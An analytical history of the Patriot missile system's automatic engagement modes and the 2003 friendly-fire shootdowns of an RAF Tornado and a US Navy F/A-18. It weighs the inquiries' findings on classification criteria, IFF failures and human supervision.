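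No headquarters can direct every shot in a large air battle, so under the same manual, controllers are to manage by exception, stepping in only to stop prohibited engagements. A battery in automatic mode already works this way. If people at each level wait for a reason to object, a mistaken engagement can pass through the whole chain without anyone actively approving it.

Self-defense engagements can also bypass most of the chain of command. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Tornado engagement as permissible self-defense because the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. If the system had classified it as an aircraft, someone higher up would normally have decided whether to fire.

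### A mode from a nuclear defense system

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s. Its operators gave permission to begin, and the computer then controlled most of the battle.

Hawley considers this a sensible design for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there, and failing to fire could have allowed a warhead to destroy a city. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft, airliners and enemy aircraft may all be flying at once. A rule that makes the system fire readily is much more dangerous there, even if it identifies missiles equally well.

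The only evidence for the inheritance is one conversation that Hawley recalled decades later. His criticism does not depend on it, since a mode can suit nuclear war better than crowded airspace no matter who first designed it. During Patriot's development, he and his colleagues found that its engagement logic could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough for use against aircraft.

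His main complaint is that the automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none" arrangement, with few "decision leverage points" where operators could influence the logic while it ran. The 1987 manual describes dozens of settings, but crews make most of these choices, such as where to draw a corridor, before an engagement. Once the system is about to fire on a particular track, the operator can do little except stop it or relabel the target. The operator cannot, for example, tell the computer to treat that track more cautiously or to require one more piece of evidence before firing.

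The events of 2003 support Hawley on this point. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any automatic launch. The engagement logic did not provide a pause for this, so they created one with a hardware setting, keeping the launchers on standby. But Hawley also mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode," which suggests that crews could by then automate engagements against missiles while still approving shots at aircraft. If so, the choice was less absolute than "all-or-none" implies, though this separation made correct classification even more important.

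### How automatic became normal

Hawley recalls that when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. The mode remained in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In 1988, the Army began upgrading Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In his account, crews switched to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scuds were too fast and complicated for operators to control each step.

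In its February 1987 manual, however, four years before the Gulf War, the Army had already called automatic "the preferred engagement mode" because it expected future conflicts to be so intense. Hawley may be describing guidance that the Army had reversed within three years, or advice that existed alongside a different official position. He does mention that some in the Army had favored automatic mode since the late 1970s. Either way, the Army endorsed automatic mode before the Gulf War, and using it in combat then made the Army much more confident in it.

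Hawley thinks this confidence was excessive. He reports anecdotes of near-fratricides in 1991 that people blamed on errors in classification and identification, but gives no count of them. The following year he wrote a paper on the risks of automation in air defense and urged Patriot's developers to be cautious, without success. He is well informed, but because later events proved him right, he may remember the warnings as clearer than they seemed at the time. In his 2007 report, he described operators becoming supervisors "by degrees" over 25 years, as engineers added automation to deal with new threats. His later account describes a less gradual change. The 1987 manual fits the 2007 version better.

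Hawley does not object to automatic fire against ballistic missiles, and he accepts that a large salvo would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. His early warnings concerned aircraft.

The Patriot radar picks up aircraft at shorter range when it is searching for ballistic missiles, as the U.S. Army reminded planners in the 1997 manual. Crews who set up their battery for the Scud threat therefore had less time to identify a friendly jet.

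### Who wrote the rules

According to Scharre, the automation on an Aegis ship carries out the captain's intentions, whereas in a Patriot battery in 2003 it carried out those of the designers and testers, which the operators might not have fully understood.

In a 2007 report, Hawley traces the Patriot operators' errors to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He adds that crews' training and procedures did not cover the misclassification problem, even though it was known.

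The contrast is overstated for identification, though. In the invented example, the crew's corridor, its choice of point set and its decision about pop-ups each determined whether the system classified the jet as hostile. These are judgments about a particular battlefield, much like those an Aegis doctrine review board makes, though in Patriot the battalion usually makes them. The U.S. Army preferred to have battalions enter the shared settings and send them to every battery by data link, because batteries with different settings would classify the same aircraft differently. A Patriot operator might never have discussed the corridor on the screen, but an Aegis sailor might also never have discussed the doctrine statements that the ship's board wrote months before. Aegis captains also depend on the manufacturer, whose software produces the classifications that their doctrine statements act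 on.

Scharre's contrast is most accurate about what a crew can do when it distrusts a classification. An Aegis board can add a condition to its firing rule, such as a maximum height. As far as the public manuals show, a Patriot crew had no table for entering such a condition. It could leave automatic mode or overrule the computer one track at a time, but changing the criteria required new software. The Army issued this software in numbered versions. The third appears in the 1997 manual, and the sixth, which addressed many of the problems that the war in Iraq had exposed, came only after the shootdowns.

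## The inquiry into the Tornado shot down in March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq to land. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defense. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found. The U.S. Army held its own inquiry, but Hawley, who drew on its reports for his 2007 study, described them as classified.

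### A descent that looked like an attack

The aircraft, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair heading for Ali Al Salem air base. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew confirmed that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began his descent.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 m) and instantly killed the pilot and navigator. Neither had tried to eject. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

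The board used the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it exchanged information with the U.S. Army's investigators. It listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The table groups them by where the fault lay. The last column is a judgment, based on the board's reasoning where it gave any.

| Contributory factor | Where the fault lay | Would the crew have fired without it? |
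|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The rule | No, if narrower criteria had excluded the descent |
| Rules of engagement | The organization | Probably not, if they had required more evidence |
| Firing doctrine and training | The crew and those who trained it | Probably not, if the crew had waited long enough |
| Autonomous operation | The inputs, through a decision by the organization | Less likely |
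| IFF procedures (no Mode 1 codes) | The inputs | Unclear |
| The Tornado's IFF fault | The inputs | No |
| Routing and airspace control | The organization | Perhaps not, on another route |
| Instructions to aircrew | The organization | Probably yes |

### Criteria for every missile in the world

The board found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it started descending toward Ali Al Salem. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

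The error came from the choice of which missiles to cover, not from a software bug. The computer correctly applied the criteria it had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of missile comes in at 250 to 400 m/s on a path 5 to 15 degrees below the horizontal, and another dives at 700 to 1,000 m/s and 30 to 60 degrees. An aircraft descending at 250 m/s and 6 degrees fits the profile of the slower missile. If the enemy has only the faster type, a rule written for that enemy does not match the aircraft, but a rule written for both types does. The rule becomes broader still if it uses a single speed range and a single angle range to span both missiles, because it then also covers a slow, steep dive that neither can fly. The Army has not published Patriot's actual criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether they took that form.

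Broad criteria were useful because the Army sends Patriot units all over the world, and a battery that fails to recognize an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and leave the troops behind it open to ballistic missiles. Intelligence about Iraq's arsenal could also have been wrong. But the danger of broad criteria grows with the number of friendly aircraft nearby, and this battery stood near the approach to a busy air base, where every returning pilot descended toward the ground. The Times' report on the board's findings, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), added that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the whole war. Nobody could have been sure of that on the third day of air strikes, but the board asked only that the criteria match what was already known.

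It is less clear who could have narrowed the criteria. In his MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues that the battalion could have passed on narrower criteria by voice and that the crew could have typed them in. He cites no manual for this, and the Army's 1987 manual describes no table for entering them. If he is right, people in Kuwait missed a chance to correct the rule. Otherwise, the error was already in the software when the battery left the United States, and no one in the theater could have removed it.

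The board also criticized the rules of engagement, which it considered "not robust enough" to keep a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and then attacked. Such rules cannot change how a computer classifies a track, but they can determine whether that classification is enough to fire on, as it was in this case. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that the battery's weapons control status was "tight" rather than "free." That restriction did not protect the Tornado, because the system had classified it as a hostile missile.

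A stricter order might have required a second piece of evidence, such as a report of an Iraqi aircraft in a position to launch an anti-radiation missile. The Times reports that Iraq's air force never joined the fighting, so the crew would have received no such report. Under this order, a real missile could arrive before the report did. Still, the order would have allowed the Army to keep broad criteria as a warning without also treating them as permission to fire.

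### Silence from the Tornado

The board was most definite about the Tornado's IFF, concluding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It inferred that the IFF was faulty because it found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered an IFF query at any time during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, because the investigators found that some such failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. They ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the set off.

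An RAF unit with Rapier missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it did not report ZG710 or log a fault. The board listed this among the signs that the aircraft's IFF had been serviceable. McCarthy points out that the unit may have failed to query the aircraft or to notice the missing reply. He also asks why no air traffic controller or radar aircraft noticed the missing replies during the rest of the flight. The board's published findings do not answer this question.

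Patriot treated the lack of a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query as one sign that a track was a missile, so the Tornado's missing reply helped it qualify as one. The crew then saw that the track had not answered an IFF query. To them this would have looked like confirmation, but the classification was already partly based on the missing reply.

Three safeguards failed together in the accident: target identification, IFF and the human operator. They depended on one another, although *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report by Scharre for the think tank CNAS, describes them as independent. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. But if an IFF failure causes a wrong classification half the time, and the operator always accepts the classification, all three fail together once in 200. These numbers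 are invented, but the dependence is in the board's own findings, and it makes the accident much less improbable than three unrelated failures would be.

The battery's own IFF equipment was working in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the Tornado's fault. A power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too, so the codes could have saved the aircraft only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone. The ground check covered only Mode 4, so it does not show whether Mode 1 was also affected.

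### A battery without its radios

The battery was operating autonomously, here meaning without direct control from its battalion. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew had no data link and could see little of the airspace beyond its own radar picture. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Cove mentions that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, a clue that a fuller picture might have included.

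McCarthy judges that once the symbol had appeared, the radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about the track and get an answer in time. But the relay was also available before the engagement, when a delay of several minutes would hardly have mattered. Someone could have used it then to read out the Mode 1 codes or to warn the crew that friendly aircraft would be descending toward the battery.

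McCarthy describes the decision to operate without the link as deliberate. The alternative was to leave troops with less protection against the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing at Kuwait. The missile threat was a good reason to switch the battery on, but a weaker reason to leave its authority to engage other targets unchanged. The article on The Cove recommends adjusting the rules of engagement and weapons control status whenever a battery operates in isolation.

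### Routes and instructions

ZG710 kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles were likely to fly. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if they had. The coroner at the October 2006 inquest in Oxford gave this more weight. According to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006), he criticized the placing of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and called the deaths "entirely avoidable."

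There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The board also found that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. Better instructions would probably not have saved this aircraft, because Main and Williams believed that their IFF was working and had no reason to follow instructions for flying without it. The board may have listed the instructions because they endangered future crews. That is sensible in a safety inquiry, but it means that a factor's inclusion on the list does not prove that it contributed to the loss.

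### How long the crew had

The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley and others later traced these habits to the whole Army air defense force. This crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on threats from Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. The board called the crew "fully trained," while the coroner said it was inadequately trained. Both descriptions can be true, since soldiers may complete a course that does not prepare them for the job.

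If the crew had held its fire, the board believed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. How much this matters depends on how long the crew had, and the accounts differ:

- The board gave the crew about one minute to decide whether to engage.
- Hawley gave a decision time of less than 10 seconds in his 2007 report.
- The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, and also repeats the board's figure of about one minute for the decision.

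These figures probably measure different intervals. The three minutes include the interceptor's flight. The Times places the Tornado about 16 miles (26 km) from the battery when it was hit, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s would cover that distance in 26 seconds. That leaves about two and a half minutes between classification and launch, more than enough time for a one-minute decision. No public source explains what happened in the rest of that time.

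Hawley does not state when his 10 seconds began or ended, and he gives the figure in a sentence about the time available against ballistic missiles, although this battery thought it was facing an anti-radiation missile. He may have meant the time the crew took, in which case it could have used 10 of its 60 seconds and fired early, as its training encouraged. He may also have meant the last part of a longer process. The board's figure of one minute has the best support because the board had the flight recorder and the witnesses. The Times also gives 60 seconds, but it was reporting the board's findings, so it is not separate confirmation.

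The three-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with The Times's report that the Tornado descended rapidly from 23,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 5,060 feet (1,540 m) between that height and the point of impact. If this took three minutes at a typical speed of 250 m/s, the average descent angle was only 2 degrees, which is gentle even for an airliner. If it took one minute, the angle was about 6 degrees. So either the computer classified the Tornado before the descent was properly under way, or one of the reported figures is wrong, or the criteria were broad enough to match an almost level flight path.

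How much the crew's haste was to blame depends on how long the track had held its classification before the launch. If it had held it for two and a half minutes, another 10 or 20 seconds might not have changed it. If the crew fired within seconds of the symbol's appearance, it had much more to gain by waiting. But waiting is dangerous against a real missile, which at 1,000 m/s covers 26 km in 26 seconds, and the crew had not been trained to tell a real missile from a misclassified track.

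### Which mode the battery was in

Sources disagree about whether a human had to approve the shot. In the CNAS report, Scharre writes that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator accepted the wrong classification and authorized the launch. According to an article in Breaking Defense, Patriot batteries were operating in automatic mode at the time.

The board did not say which mode the system was in, but its description fits Scharre's account better. It wrote that the crew launched the missile, had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and could have delayed firing. This suggests that the crew fired the missile themselves, rather than supervising a system that fired automatically.

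The claim about automatic mode may come from a misreading of Hawley, whose 2017 paper the Breaking Defense article quotes. He writes that putting the launchers on standby after the shootdown let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode." This implies that batteries had been using automatic mode, but Hawley does not say which mode this battery was using against this target. The word "autonomous" probably also caused confusion. Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment had not arrived. The term describes the battery's isolation from headquarters and does not indicate who fired.

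Scharre explains in his book that Patriot crews can also set the mode separately for each type of threat. The battery may therefore have been in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles, so two witnesses could have described the same console differently. However, Scharre also writes that the Army did not order its units to use manual mode, his name for semi-automatic, against anti-radiation missiles until after the shootdown. Some batteries must have been free to use automatic mode against them before then. A human probably approved this shot, but no public official document settles the question.

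If so, the accident is a poor argument against automatic fire and a better one against relying on human approval. The crew could stop the system from firing, but they had about a minute to do so and almost no information except what the computer supplied.

### No negligence, and eight factors

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, announced its own conclusions on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary came out. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

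The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed its rules, but treated the rules and the training behind them as part of the cause. The finding that the crew followed procedure clears the crew, but because two allies died, it also counts against the procedure. Central Command's emphasis on the transponder is defensible, since a working one would have saved the aircraft. But it is incomplete, because a safe firing rule has to allow for transponders that fail. Ivor Caplin, a British defense minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame," according to The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004).

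The lieutenant in charge of the Patriot crew stayed at her post during the investigation. Scharre reports that her battery shot down a ballistic missile the next night and made 45 percent of the successful ballistic missile engagements in the war. The same training to react quickly and trust the system that led to the deaths of two airmen also helped the battery shoot down ballistic missiles.

An inquiry of this kind can establish the sequence of events and identify conditions without which the accident would not have happened, but it is much worse at dividing responsibility among them. Either removing the IFF fault or tightening the criteria would have saved the Tornado, so neither condition can be called the cause. Investigators choose between them according to what they expect can be fixed. McCarthy, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, objects to explaining accidents as a chain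 of failures for a similar reason. Investigators tend to follow the chain back to a broken part or an operator's mistake and stop there, although the parts may interact dangerously even when each one works as designed. His analysis extends up through the battalion and the land and air commands to the headquarters in Qatar. But he relied mainly on the board's published facts, so his analysis reorganizes the evidence more than it adds to it.

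One accident is also not enough to estimate how often the rule would fail. The board did not report how many other returning aircraft had matched the criteria, or how many had flown past Patriot batteries with a dead transponder and landed safely. If dozens had, the battery crew's decision to fire was unusual, but if ZG710 was the first, the rule may have been certain to fail as soon as these conditions occurred together.

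The board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry of Defence published five. These included more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who operated in it. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more: testing every aircraft's IFF by query and reply after takeoff, installing a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and reviewing how the air operations center worked with other forces.

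Most of these changes concerned the aircraft and British or joint procedures. None of the published changes required narrower criteria for Patriot, although the board had listed the criteria first among the contributory factors. The rule belonged to the US Army, and the board could only recommend that its full report be sent to the American investigators and that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

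## The F/A-18 shot down in April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders kept the automatic mode but had crews leave their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could recheck a track before anything fired. UPI (2003) reported that a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, told his aircrews that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement." On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, two Patriot interceptors hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, the battalion's order to take the launchers off standby triggered the launch.

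### False tracks before the shootdown

Patriot crews had been seeing false ballistic missile tracks since before the invasion. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who traveled with a Patriot battalion, described them in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Some matched nothing in the sky, and others were friendly aircraft. In a command post in Kuwait, soldiers were watching a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

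A battery in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it.

The computer usually corrected such mistakes itself, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, but not always in time. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (Military.com, 2004) quotes a log of the air battle from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss. A battery "auto engaged a spurious track," and the missile launched before the crew could override the system. Commanders therefore had good reason to want a pause when they introduced the standby procedure, because automatic mode had already fired at a target that did not exist.

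### The night of 2 April

White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. U.S. Central Command took 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The three crews became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same real threat.

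The agreement between the two batteries and the command center was weaker evidence than it seemed. A Patriot battalion's control van has no radar, so the command center could only interpret the data the batteries sent. The batteries had separate radars but the same kind of software, and a single source of interference could have misled both.

Riggs had left the second battery, Echo, before that night, but his sources told him its screens showed a track unlike any of the earlier false ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo's own position.

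The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

### How the safeguard changed the order

The track already met the firing rule when the director spoke. The computer had classified it as a ballistic missile and predicted that it would hit something the battery was defending. In automatic mode, the system would fire at such a track as soon as a launcher was able to.

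| Mode | Launchers on standby | After the order to make them ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch is possible | The system waits for an operator to authorize the shot |
| Automatic | No launch is possible | The system fires unless someone stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, automatic and semi-automatic mode produced the same result, so it was easy to forget which one was on. In semi-automatic mode, the order to make the launchers ready was a routine preparation, and a separate decision to fire would follow. In automatic mode, there was no later decision. Because the launchers had been put on standby, human approval now came from making them ready instead of from using the engagement switch, but the order was still worded as a preparation.

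The software could register that a launcher had become available, but it had no data field for whether an officer had taken a second look at the track. A commander who wanted each shot to require approval could have used semi-automatic mode. Hawley does not explain why commanders preferred the workaround, but they may have wanted to keep the fast response of automatic mode against a salvo.

Aegis crews use a similar arrangement when they activate Auto-Special with the firing key on red. In the simulator run that Scharre watched, turning the key launched a missile within seconds, as readying the launchers did here. But the Aegis officer who turned the key knew that it would fire the weapon and was in the same room as the crew that had activated the doctrine. On 2 April, the battalion gave the order, but the mode that determined its effect was set at the batteries.

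Patriot crews could set a delay of up to 30 seconds before an automatic launch, called the operator override time, which might have provided another pause. No public account includes Echo's setting or whether the time ran while the launchers were on standby. If it did, it could have run out before the order, leaving no delay.

Waiting before firing can protect friendly aircraft if crews have the time. UPI describes a simulation from the 1990s in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 percent and let no additional hostile aircraft through. The result does not apply to ballistic missiles, which may arrive within that minute. The crews at Karbala believed they were facing one, so they had to end the standby when they most needed to check the target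 again.

### How the interceptors found White's aircraft

White died because the interceptors steered toward an object other than the one the computer had reported. Patriot's ground computer sends an interceptor toward the target's expected position. Near that position, the PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor in 2003, turns on its own radar seeker and steers itself, using a collar of 180 small rocket motors to make sharp corrections at the end. It destroys the target by colliding with it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a pair of PAC-3s killed White.

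In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up the F/A-18 instead. He describes the jet as "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time." Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that this should not have been possible, because a seeker should search only a limited area. He said the interceptors had nevertheless made large course corrections to reach aircraft on paths very different from those of their supposed targets. He concluded that something was wrong with how the interceptors locked on and homed.

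The disagreement is about how selective the seeker was. If the computer had predicted a missile closing at 1,000 m/s, a seeker that checked speed could have rejected a jet at 250 m/s. A more tolerant seeker would be better at catching a missile that swerved or broke up, but more likely to accept the wrong object. The Army has not published the PAC-3's limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether this seeker malfunctioned or worked as designed.

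IFF offered White little protection. According to a May 2003 press report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Patriot did not check for an IFF reply from a target it had classified as a missile. If Hawley is right that the track was false, even a correct reply might not have helped. The computer could have labeled White's own track "friend" and still fired at the false track nearby, and the interceptor could then have hit his aircraft.

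### Where the false track came from

The published accounts disagree about what the crews had on their screens and what the battalion meant by its order.

| Account | The track | Its cause | The battalion's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2004 | White's jet, mistaken for a missile | Not explained | Go to launch status, to stop the missile |
| Riggs, 2004 | White's jet, displayed as a missile | Not established | Bring up the launchers, which began an automatic launch |
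| Postol, 2005 | A false target that the system linked to a real aircraft | Probably interference between Patriot radars | Not discussed |
| Hawley, 2017 | A false track with no missile behind it | Electromagnetic interference | Get ready, without yet firing |

Postol's explanation depends on how a radar measures distance. The radar times the echo of each pulse it sends, and each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 m. If a battery picks up the echo of a neighboring battery's pulse but times it from its own, it gets the direction about right and the distance wrong. A hypothetical drift of 7 microseconds per second between the two radars' timing would make a stationary object appear to move at about 1,050 m/s, which is a plausible speed for a ballistic missile.

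This mechanism would also make White's death less of a coincidence than Hawley suggests. If the stray echo came off White's jet, the false target would lie in roughly the same direction as the jet, so an interceptor flying toward it might well pass close to the jet.

Some evidence suggests that interference contributed to the shootdown. The Arms Control Association described an after-action report that named it as a possible contributor and called for a study of the problem. MIT Technology Review quotes John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, as saying that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries close together. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, suspected the software instead. In the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, he called the radar "excellent" and questioned whether the software used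 its data properly to tell aircraft from missiles.

Riggs's sources said that the command center's screen showed a ballistic missile and a second, unknown target, which supports Central Command. There were two jets, so the simplest reading is that the "missile" was White's aircraft and the unknown target was the other F/A-18, which another battery's screen later also showed as a missile. If the missile had been a false track separate from both jets, the screen should have shown three targets. But an aircraft in level flight should not have produced a launch point and an impact point unless false data had contaminated its track. Postol's idea of a false target linked to a real aircraft best explains both the number of targets and the launch and impact points.

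Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had "misclassified" the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. He may have been using shorthand, or he may have learned more by 2017. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen.

If the computer misclassified an accurate track of a jet, a firing rule with stricter limits on speed or height could have excluded it. If interference gave the track the speed and path of a missile, no limit on those measurements would have helped. The rule would have needed evidence from outside the radar, such as a launch report from "Space command," which, according to the battle log, confirmed that the earlier track was spurious. A Pentagon official suggested to UPI that crews could "create a fence" so that no aircraft could be a target, but a fence based on the computer's classification would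 also have failed here.

### Who could have stopped the shot

Central Command's investigators blamed both mistaken identity and a breach of procedure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes their summary, which says the command center "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to launch status, violating "proper procedures for obtaining launch status." The investigators did not say which procedures. Their wording suggests that the center wanted to fire, but Hawley writes that the director did not want to. The Washington Post reported that the center ordered the launch of two missiles.

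Hawley's version of the order is more convincing. The investigators described an order about the battery's status, and Riggs's sources independently told him that the order triggered an automatic launch. The director's intention is harder to establish because Hawley is the only public source for it. He read documents from the official inquiries and discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, but he published this account 14 years after the event.

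The one check available to Echo's crew before the launch was to call up the track's detailed data and see whether it was moving as fast as a missile. According to Riggs, the interceptors launched before anyone did this. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 when its symbol also changed to a missile's. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the data. They had more time because they were farther back, so the comparison does not show that Echo's crew was careless, but it does show that a Patriot crew with time to examine the data could doubt both the computer and its headquarters.

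The Army's board of inquiry focused on the period after launch. It recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general for failing to terminate the engagement. The board believed there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Patriot crews could use a "hold fire" command, which destroys missiles in flight.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past event as more predictable than it was. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that they knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The timing supports his view. White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and his father, citing Navy officials, gave figures in different interviews ranging from about four to ten seconds for the time until impact. In that time the director would have had to realize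 that the target was not a missile and get an order to the battery.

Hawley's objection is less persuasive when applied to the minutes and days before the launch. Nobody needed hindsight to know that Patriot displayed false missiles, since Riggs had watched this battalion's officers report them daily. But that knowledge counts at least as much against the senior commanders who kept automatic mode in use and relied on launcher status to restrain it. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted." Her statement is compatible with Hawley's account if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

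### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado shootdown, a U.S. Air Force F-16 pilot detected a radar lock about 30 miles south of Najaf and fired a missile that homes on radar emissions. It hit an American Patriot radar but injured nobody. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Coyle said the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army...*, citing a history of the air war, quotes an unapologetic F-16 pilot who said that Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and now had one fewer radar to do it with.

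The incident is weak evidence of whether the F-16 would have matched Patriot's firing rules. A radar lock can precede a launch, but Patriot did not fire, possibly because its launchers were already on standby or because the pilot fired first. No public account explains how the system had classified the jet.

The F-16 incident could be better evidence about supervision. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while taking cover, which would have left nobody to stop a launch. However, Riggs, who was with the battery, told CBS News that when the F-16's missile struck, everyone thought it was an Iraqi mortar attack. The article may therefore have the order of events wrong, and the crew may have taken cover only after the missile struck.

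The F-16's weapon was also a real anti-radiation missile, the threat that Patriot's broad classification criteria were meant to catch. A returning Tornado had met those criteria the day before, but they did not protect this radar. The launchers' status could also explain that, so the episode is not a fair test of the criteria.

### The loss of engagement authority

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that a battery could then engage only with specific authorization from the Air Force controlling authority, but he gives no date for the order. Riggs's sources said that Echo still had authority to shoot the day after White died, when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once and it had lost contact with the battalion. Its officers no longer trusted the system and held their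 fire. Trench Art describes a milder restriction, a ban on fully automatic launcher modes. Commanders may have imposed both, since one limits the machine's settings and the other limits who may approve a shot.

The new order would have prevented both shootdowns if crews had obeyed it and the Air Force had recognized the aircraft as friendly. It also barred a battery that had lost communications from firing at all. Previously, such a battery could fire in self-defense on its own commander's decision, as the one that shot down the Tornado did.

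Even a battery with working radios would have struggled to get permission in time. By Bertuccelli's estimates, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile flies for as little as three minutes, and Patriot can take 100 seconds to get ready to fire. If the interceptor then flies for 20 seconds, the battery has one minute to send a request up the chain of command and receive an answer. This assumes that the radar detects the missile at launch and that only one is coming.

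Hawley concludes that the order effectively "took Patriot out of the fight." Central Command had credited the system with destroying all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles after the order, so no missile killed anyone while a battery waited for permission. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

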